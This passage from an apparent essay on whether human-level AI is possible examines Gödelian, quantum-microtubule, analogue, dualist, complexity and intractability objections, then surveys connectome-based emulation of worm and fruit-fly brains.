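Most of the dispute concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that S can prove this conditional statement too. But S can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. So the person outdoes the computer only if she knows that S is consistent. She may well know this about a small textbook system. But a system that captured all her mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as her brain, and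 there is no reason to think she could tell by inspecting it whether it would ever contradict itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf raised a similar objection in 1967, that we might be Turing machines too complicated for us to construct our own Gödel sentence.

Turing had already answered this kind of argument in his 1950 paper. He agreed that any particular machine must fail on some questions, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also thought people give wrong answers too often to take much satisfaction in a machine's mistakes. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so if people are machines that sometimes contradict themselves, there may be no true sentence that they can't prove.

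Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we give up when we notice them. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent machine might assert anything, and people don't. This is a fair objection to the simplest kind of inconsistent machine, but a contradiction could stay hidden for a long time, or people might reason in a way that stops it from spreading. Even expert mathematicians can take years to notice an error. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood exposed the flaw only in 1890.

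The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested that people have the same kind of blind spot as machines. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that their minds work on different principles from his.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a more careful one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning powers are exactly those of a system F, and that she knows this. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, made up of F plus the statement that she is F. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she has used nothing beyond F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes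 from this contradiction that no formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers thought this version avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier ones, because the mathematician doesn't have to inspect F to know whether it is sound. He blamed the contradiction on a different assumption, that she knows for certain that her own reasoning is consistent. To see why, let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". If she believed G, she would also be aware of believing it, and her beliefs would contradict each other. So if she is consistent, she doesn't believe G, which makes G true. If she is also certain that she is consistent, she will conclude that G is true. But then she believes G, so her beliefs are inconsistent after all.

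This derivation doesn't assume that she is a computer. A mind with powers beyond any computer would run into the same trouble if it were certain of its own consistency. So we have to give up that certainty whether or not we are computers, and Penrose's argument fails without it.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, likewise concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is non-mechanical.

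Even a successful Gödel argument might not rule out human-level AI, because the standard is what an average person can do, and an average person has never worked out a Gödel sentence. The one for a system as complicated as a brain would probably be too long for anybody to read. A machine that could never produce it might still match people at everything they actually do. When another critic pointed out that any human's total output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it, Lucas answered that he was concerned with what a mind could do in principle. That may save his claim about the nature of the mind, but it doesn't identify a task at which a machine would do worse than a person.

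### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose reasoned that if mathematical understanding is not computable, the brain must use some physical process that is not computable either. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. So Penrose looked to a future theory that would combine quantum mechanics with gravity. Chalmers remarks that a reader who rejects the Gödel argument has little reason to accept that the brain uses such a process.

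Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells and have walls made of a protein called tubulin. In their model, each tubulin molecule can be in a superposition, a quantum combination of two shapes, and many molecules share a single quantum state. The two shapes put the molecule's mass in slightly different places. Penrose holds that gravity makes such a combination unstable, so it eventually collapses into one shape or the other. He places the non-computable step in this collapse, which then influences what the neurons do. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, gives an example in which a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules would collapse after half a second. That is about the number of molecules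 that would be involved if a tenth of the tubulin in a thousand neurons took part.

The superposition has to survive until then. In warm, wet tissue, other particles keep interacting with the molecule, and each interaction carries away information about where the molecule is. This process, called decoherence, destroys the superposition. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly it would happen. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides of its membrane at once. He calculated that this state would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and a superposition in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule's superposition would be at least ten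 billion times too short.

Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about whole neurons, which their model doesn't require to be in superposition. But they said he had analysed the wrong model of microtubules, one in which a travelling kink is in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In the Penrose-Hameroff model, the two positions differ by roughly the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less. After correcting for this and for the electrical forces, they calculated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin around the microtubules might extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, which is the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this objection is mistaken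 about the temperature regime.

The corrected figure is still at least ten times shorter than the fastest of Tegmark's brain processes, and thousands of times shorter than the half second in the example. The reply therefore depends on the protection that water and actin would provide, which was a suggestion about how living cells might behave, not a measurement.

Recent experiments bear on parts of the proposal. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported in 2024 that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest argued in 2025 that such findings support a quantum account of consciousness. But a drug could change how microtubules work, and so how anaesthetics act, without any long-lived superposition. Physicists at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy tested the idea of gravitational collapse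 more directly, by looking for faint radiation that its simplest version predicts. In 2020 they reported finding too little for that version to be right, but their result does not rule out versions that predict no such radiation.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) still includes quantum properties among 14 objections to the possibility of conscious digital machines. For quantum effects to rule out human-level performance by a computer, however, the brain would have to sustain lasting superpositions, and their collapse would have to follow a rule that no computer can approximate. It is hard to see how an experiment could establish that the collapse follows such a rule, since some computable rule will fit any finite set of measurements.

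### Continuous quantities and noise

A less exotic objection is that brains are analogue. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a digital computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. This could matter in theory, because Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that a neural network could solve problems that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were real numbers with unlimited digits. Those digits can, in effect, hold the answers to questions that no program could work out.

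To use those answers, the network has to read the digits exactly, and noise prevents this. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a small amount of noise limits analogue networks of this general kind to what a machine with a finite number of states can compute, and a Turing machine can imitate any such machine.

A computer can represent a neuron's voltage more precisely than the rest of the brain can detect it. According to Tegmark, the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises from about −70 to +30 millivolts when it fires, a range of 100 millivolts. Suppose that random molecular motion blurs the voltage by about a tenth of a millivolt. The rest of the brain can then distinguish only about a thousand levels, which a computer can label with ten binary digits. The standard 64-bit format for numbers divides the same range into roughly 10¹⁶ steps, far more than the brain could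 use even if the real noise were a thousand times smaller. The same reasoning applies to the exact timing of nerve signals, which Campero and colleagues say may be critically important in smell.

Turing responded to the analogue objection in 1950 by imagining an interrogator who asks an analogue machine for the value of π. A digital computer can't predict the machine's exact answer, but it can choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two apart.

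Campero and colleagues describe a further objection, from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between the brain, the body and the environment. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, so rounding errors would make a simulation drift away from the particular brain it started from. But noise would make the brain drift too, if we could return it to the same state and let it run again. Neither the simulation nor the second run would predict what the person later does, but human-level AI doesn't have to match any particular person.

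This answer assumes that the small fluctuations are noise. If some of them carry signals, the programmers would have to include them and work in finer detail. That would take more computing power, perhaps far more, but it wouldn't be a reason to think the brain uses infinitely many digits. True randomness is a separate problem, because a Turing machine following fixed rules can't generate it, and philosophers disagree about whether this refutes the physical Church-Turing thesis. An engineer can get around the problem by connecting the computer to a device that measures radioactive decay.

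Campero and colleagues conclude that we don't yet know whether brains compute anything that digital computers can't. The argument from noise doesn't fully settle this, but it makes it unlikely that being continuous is enough to give the brain such an ability.

### If an ordinary computer is not enough

Even if one of these objections succeeds, Chalmers can reply that an AI need not be a computer. He makes this reply to Lucas and Penrose, and to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that the brain does not follow rules for manipulating symbols. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be some other kind of mechanism, so neither gives us a reason to think that people couldn't build one like it.

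Lucas's argument allows this reply because he holds that a machine is essentially a concrete version of a formal system. A device that used non-computable physics would not be a machine in his sense, but it would still be human-level AI if people had built it and it could do what an average person can do. Similarly, Campero and colleagues note that an objection to strictly digital systems need not apply to neuromorphic ones, whose hardware imitates how nerve cells work.

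Anyone who has to rely on this reply should expect a longer wait for human-level AI. Engineers already have the right kind of machine if an ordinary computer is enough, and lack only the program and perhaps the speed. But if Penrose is right, they first have to discover new physics and then learn to control it in an artificial device. That could take centuries, and progress in conventional computing would be a poor guide to how long.

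### A mind outside physics

The reply works only if engineers can use whatever the brain uses. René Descartes held that the mind is not physical but moves the body by acting on the brain, a view now called interactive dualism. If he was right, copying all the matter in a brain might leave out part of what makes it work.

Some dualists can accept that human-level AI is possible. They believe that consciousness is non-physical but doesn't affect what the brain does, so a copied brain would still behave as the original does. Dualism casts doubt on human-level AI only if the non-physical mind affects behaviour. Chalmers is himself sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness.

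The physicist Henry Stapp has tried to show how it could do so even if Tegmark's calculation is right. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which has the same title as Tegmark's paper, he assumes that decoherence has a large effect on the brain and says he designed his theory to allow for it. The theory draws on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent observation keeps a quantum system from changing. Stapp suggests that mental effort can hold a pattern of brain activity in place in a similar way. *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* argues that this influence persists even after decoherence has reduced the brain to a mixture of essentially classical states. Tegmark's figures therefore don't refute the theory, but establishing it would require evidence that mental effort changes brain activity in ways that the brain's physical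 state doesn't explain.

Even that evidence would not rule out human-level AI. As Chalmers says, people might emulate non-physical processes or create them artificially. If the mind's influence on neurons followed a computable pattern, programmers could study the pattern and write it into a simulation without including a mind. If the influence looked like chance, a random source could replace it. The dualist has to show that the influence is orderly enough to make people intelligent, yet follows no pattern that any artificial device could reproduce.

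The dualist must also explain why a mind of the right kind could never become attached to something people built. Human brains grow from a single cell by ordinary physical processes, and on the dualist's view each somehow acquires a mind along the way. Turing made much the same point in 1950 in reply to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He thought that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children, since both would only be providing a home for a soul that God had made. A dualist who disagrees needs to say what happens in a growing embryo that could not happen in a laboratory, even one that produced an atom-by-atom duplicate of the finished brain.

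## Whether the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith agree that the brain is a physical system, but they claim that nobody will ever supply the equations a computer would need to calculate its behaviour. They don't claim that a computer given the right equations would be unable to do it. So they accept the first premise of the emulation argument, at least in Chalmers's loose sense of "machine", and reject the second, that we will be able to emulate the brain. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and restated it in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

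Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, with complex systems such as organisms. A complex system keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if people can't construct an adequate model of a system, more computing power won't help. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine could at best emulate the mind in part, as a weather forecast does the weather. They add that if the mind were just a machine, emulating it would only be a matter of time.

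### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. You can average a quantity in a process that involves chance by running many copies of the process and averaging over them at one moment, or by following a single copy for a very long time. The process is ergodic, for that quantity, if both methods give the same answer. Rolling a die is ergodic, because a thousand people who roll once each will average about 3.5, and so will one person who rolls a thousand times. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule spends as long in one part of the bottle as in any other, so following one molecule gives the same averages as a snapshot of them all.

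Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 will have either £150 or £60 after one round, which averages £105. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, so the average has grown by 5% again, but three of the four results are losses.

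A typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, while the player in the middle has 52p. A few enormous winners account for the average, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning has a similar problem. A learning program adjusts itself to make fewer errors on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees that good performance on those examples will carry over to new ones if both come from the same fixed distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so new examples will come from a different distribution, and even excellent performance on past ones doesn't guarantee good performance on them.

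But the gamble is easy to model. A short program that multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6 at random would produce histories just like those of real players. Landgrebe and Smith say that this example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, and the argument depends on the further claim that the behaviour of complex systems lacks regularities a model could use.

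A process can also be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose a bag contains two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one and toss it forever. Averaged over many draws, half of all tosses are heads, but each sequence approaches either 90% or 10% heads, so the process is non-ergodic. A program that had learned from many such sequences would still predict well. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that you drew the coin that favours heads.

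A program won't necessarily fail because it has no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. People have no such guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. The brain got its abilities from past evolution and experience, so a physical system can learn enough from the past to cope with an open world. Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why nobody could build another system that does the same, and the statistics of learning don't provide one.

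### Predicting a brain and producing another one

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the physicalist argument for simulating the brain. One is that the physical Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture. They add that modern physics supplies only incomplete models, which, with small exceptions, suit artificial or highly idealised settings. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to have proved that human-level AI is possible. But they claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and doubt about an argument for possibility isn't evidence of impossibility. Their own case doesn't depend on this answer, since they allow that the brain's dynamics might be computable once known.

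Another objection is that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. This would matter a great deal for predicting what a particular woman will say next Tuesday, which would require the state of her brain and of everything that will affect it by then. To produce another system as intelligent as she is, we need only some state that a working human brain could be in. There are a vast number of these, since billions of people's brains are in different states now and each brain is constantly changing. A child's brain develops without anyone measuring its starting state.

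Part of this objection still holds. A builder who doesn't need one person's exact state still needs to know how neurons respond to their inputs and how their connections change with experience. A mistake there might produce a brain that doesn't work, rather than a slightly different person. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication and psychiatric illness do harm even though they disrupt only part of the brain's functioning, and conclude that intelligent behaviour requires all of the system's processes. These cases do show that some details matter, but the slight fever and the cup of coffee show that many others don't, so a builder would have to find out which ones do.

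Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but every person also follows a single trajectory through a world they can't predict. If the simulated brain responded to events as sensibly as an average person does, it would be human-level AI, even if it forecast them badly.

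Forecasters can't predict the actual weather more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. But a weather model left running past that point still produces winds, fronts and storms of familiar kinds, even though they no longer match the real weather on any given date. Similarly, an emulated brain has to behave as a brain could, and it can do so without matching what the original brain would do.

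Landgrebe and Smith might reply that the errors won't stay within those bounds. They write in their book that the results of any approximation "will deviate exponentially from reality" (quoted in Rapaport 2024, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, takes this to suggest that complete modelling belongs to a class of very hard computing problems, but it seems more naturally to describe how errors grow in a chaotic system. Chaos alone would still leave the simulation in states that a brain could be in. Errors in the model itself could be worse, because they might carry the simulation into states that no healthy brain is ever in. Early climate models that joined an ocean to an atmosphere had a similar problem. They tended to drift towards unrealistic climates, and modellers added artificial corrections to stop them. A brain model might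 drift too, and we would have to run one to find out.

### What kind of "cannot"

Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, notes that when Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model a complex system, they could mean either that no known mathematical method does it or that no method ever could. They intend the stronger claim, since they write of impossibility for *a priori* mathematical reasons and give as their example the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. But as Rapaport points out, they offer no such proof about complex systems. They show at most that existing methods fall short.

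To support the stronger claim, Landgrebe and Smith argue that an adequate method would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have used the same argument to conclude that nobody would ever understand physics. Feynman and Heisenberg may be right, but they were predicting what mathematicians will discover. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine fails because well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, while their case against human-level AI depends on that prediction.

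The argument also depends partly on the book's definition of a complex system. According to Rapaport, the book defines complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. It follows that we can't model a complex system this well, but we would have to know already that we can't model the brain this well before we could call it complex. The book cites the complexity scientist Stefan Thurner and his colleagues here, and Rapaport quotes them as saying that complex systems are algorithmic and that people who call them incomprehensible are wrong.

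Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. For self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof, which no human driver has. They say that a machine with an inadequate model of language might respond to a cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun, but people do both too. Rapaport also borrows an argument from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that every model leaves things out and so does human thought. Anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

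People also build things they can't fully analyse. Rapaport mentions steam engines and computers, which he says are Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems beyond complete mathematical analysis. This is a good reply to the claim that engineers need a perfect model, but it doesn't show that an imperfect model of the brain will be good enough. A steam engine has few parts, and its builders could see at once whether a change helped. Rapaport's review shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved human-level AI impossible, and he claims little more than that further research may bring it closer.

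### A proof that learning is too hard

Some people answer Landgrebe and Smith with a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and his colleagues, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem covers fixed functions, while the world keeps changing. But a person's response to a changing world could still be a fixed function of everything that has happened to that person so far, so this objection isn't decisive. Their stronger objection is that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it.

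van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no method can find such a program in a practicable amount of time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of 1,000 binary digits, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion of them, which a laptop can manage in seconds. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which no computer will ever manage.

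In van Rooij and colleagues' thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows of what people might do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, within some limit on its length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If one in a hundred possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, the program only has to score slightly above 1%. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time. They also assume that a suitable program exists, because they grant that human thought is a form of computation.

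The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and have to say which of two cases you have been given. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions about hard computing problems. Most experts believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

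Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a tractable learning method that always works. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there very probably isn't one. This would be a tractable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

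Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is possible in principle but not feasible in practice, and that any systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". They draw the same conclusion about large parts of human thought, such as language, reasoning and perception. They distinguish possibility from feasibility, which many writers on both sides don't do. If they were right, the practical case for human-level AI through machine learning would fail.

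### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the source of Dr Ingenia's examples changes partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of the game, and the scenes people see have the regular structure of natural images. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have any such structure. A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well but fail on those strings, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

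So the theorem shows only that no tractable method can learn every pattern that some efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, is quick to compute, but it scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody expects a program to learn the pattern from examples.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Suppose we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. Every step of the proof works just as well as before, so it would imply that no program could learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

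Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists. A method that ignored all the examples and wrote out that program would solve the problem for human behaviour almost instantly. We can't use this method because we don't know what the program is, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem, which concerns methods that have to work for every distribution.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and the task may be unfair if they don't. For example, no program could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random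 key used only once), but an average person without the pad couldn't either.

A repaired proof would also have to account for how every learning method favours some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had an architecture that suited natural images. Some method might suit human behaviour equally well, even if a blind search would take longer than the age of the universe. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human behaviour is intractable to learn, not that it is tractable or that anyone has found such a method.

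A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumptions. But as with other arguments from evolution, observer selection makes luck harder to dismiss.

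Children are a better example, because billions of them have learned to behave like people, each from a few years of experience, and that can't be luck. Evolution has prepared their brains for the job, so their success shows only that learning human behaviour is feasible for a system with the right starting point. Finding that starting point may be the hard part, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it is.

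### Copying what is inside

Dr Ingenia sees only situations and behaviour. Someone who copies a brain also has measurements of its neurons and connections, and the theorem does not cover what anyone could do with those. Even a valid proof that nobody can learn human behaviour from examples would therefore not rule out copying a brain. Similarly, reconstructing a complicated program from its output might be hopeless, but a person with access to the file can quickly copy it without understanding it.

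Patricia Rich, a co-author of the 2024 theorem, and her colleagues have published related results in which a scientist knows about a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour. As Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes them, this scientist, called Dr Conjectura, tries to infer a cognitive process that would explain the behaviour, and this problem is intractable too. But someone copying a brain could succeed by accurately reproducing the relevant parts and connections, without knowing what algorithm they carry out.

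In practice the difference is less clear-cut. A scan may show that two neurons are connected but not how strongly one affects the other, so modellers may have to estimate the strength from recordings of the neurons' activity. That is learning from data, and it could be hard. The difficulty depends on how real neurons behave and how much the scan has already shown, so a result about the worst possible distribution is a poor guide to it.

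Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies to copying, because they say that the parts of an organism are complex systems too. In a passage that Rapaport quotes from their book, they argue that to engineer life we would have to model all the parts an organism needs to survive and reproduce, and that we fail at this first step because those parts are too complex. The artificial ear is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, though parts deep in the brain may be much harder to replace.

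## How far the copying of brains has come

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. But researchers have mapped every neuron in several worms and fruit flies, and programs built from those maps reproduce some of what the animals do. This work is the most direct evidence on whether we will be able to emulate a human brain.

### Three tasks and a ladder of detail

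Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity, and running a model built from both.

Mapping starts with a dead brain, which technicians preserve chemically, cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

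Brain activity has to be recorded in a living animal. Electrodes can detect each spike, the brief electrical pulse most neurons use to signal, but only in a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging makes active neurons glow under a microscope and can cover about a million neurons in a mouse, though it is often too slow to distinguish single spikes. Modellers use the connectome to decide which neurons to connect, and the recordings to set how those neurons respond and to check the finished model against the real brain.

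They also have to decide how much detail to include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of eleven levels, from a few interacting modules at the top to the quantum behaviour of particles at the bottom. For most levels they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). These are the main ones:

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
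|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Single neurons that spike | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| The above, plus the cell's small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| The above, plus its proteins | 10²⁶ |
| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ |

Most participants at the workshop behind the 2008 study guessed that the right level of detail was somewhere between spiking neurons and the cell's small molecules. JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By the table's estimates, it could already run a human brain made of simple spiking neurons, but a model with ion channels would need ten thousand such machines. The table doesn't show which level is enough, so modellers have to build copies at one level and see where they go wrong. They have started with very small animals.

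### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. It can crawl, find food, sleep and learn to avoid a smell. John White and his colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map combined pieces from five worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Biologists have since made about ten more maps, each from a single worm.

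Emulating the worm takes more than a wiring map. Programmers have had the map for decades, and simulating 302 simple neurons takes very little computing. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, copied the wiring, but researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the programmers had to infer the rest from other species. When they compared their model with the tracks of real worms, it achieved basic locomotion, but its neurons received no sensory feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, includes that feedback and reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl. Neither model comes close to reproducing everything a worm does.

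Another group trained neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks had no body and produced no behaviour. They are closer to simulations than emulations because they learned from recorded activity rather than from the wiring.

Even in this animal, nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons at once. One of the largest data sets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, recorded for 16 minutes each at fewer than two snapshots a second. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled along different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals, called neuropeptides, that spread outside the synapses.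 Biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor, none of which appears in a wiring diagram.

Forty years without a validated worm emulation is evidence that a wiring map leaves out a lot. It is weaker evidence that the task is very hard, because few people have tried and the tools for activating a worm's neurons with light date only from 2005. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

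### The fruit fly

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Hundreds of people helped map one female's brain, and the map was published in 2024. Proofreading its first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a working model using almost no other information.

In Shiu's model every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls as signals arrive, and drifts back towards rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by a constant, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*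 (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reuses Shiu's constant and timings. With those values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. The average connection in the paper's map has three synapses, so a neuron normally fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

Shiu's team adjusted only that constant, until sugar on the fly's taste neurons activated the motor neuron that extends its feeding tube. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. The model had no body and could not learn. Still, this is good evidence that a model can leave out nearly all the detail inside neurons and reproduce some behaviour, which supports the idea that a fairly coarse copy can work. The result may not carry over to people because,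 as Mineault points out, flies' brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what their neurons do, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex.

The 2024 map lacked the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, according to the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Researchers also have a similar map of a female, and they can now follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that drive the muscles.

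Minnick and colleagues ran the female map in a simulated body, using Shiu's settings unchanged. The virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached only 18%. This is weaker evidence that the real wiring steers the fly than it seems, because Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule compares the smell on the fly's two sides and turns the body by an amount that depends on one number from the network, the "valence", which measures how attractive the smell is.

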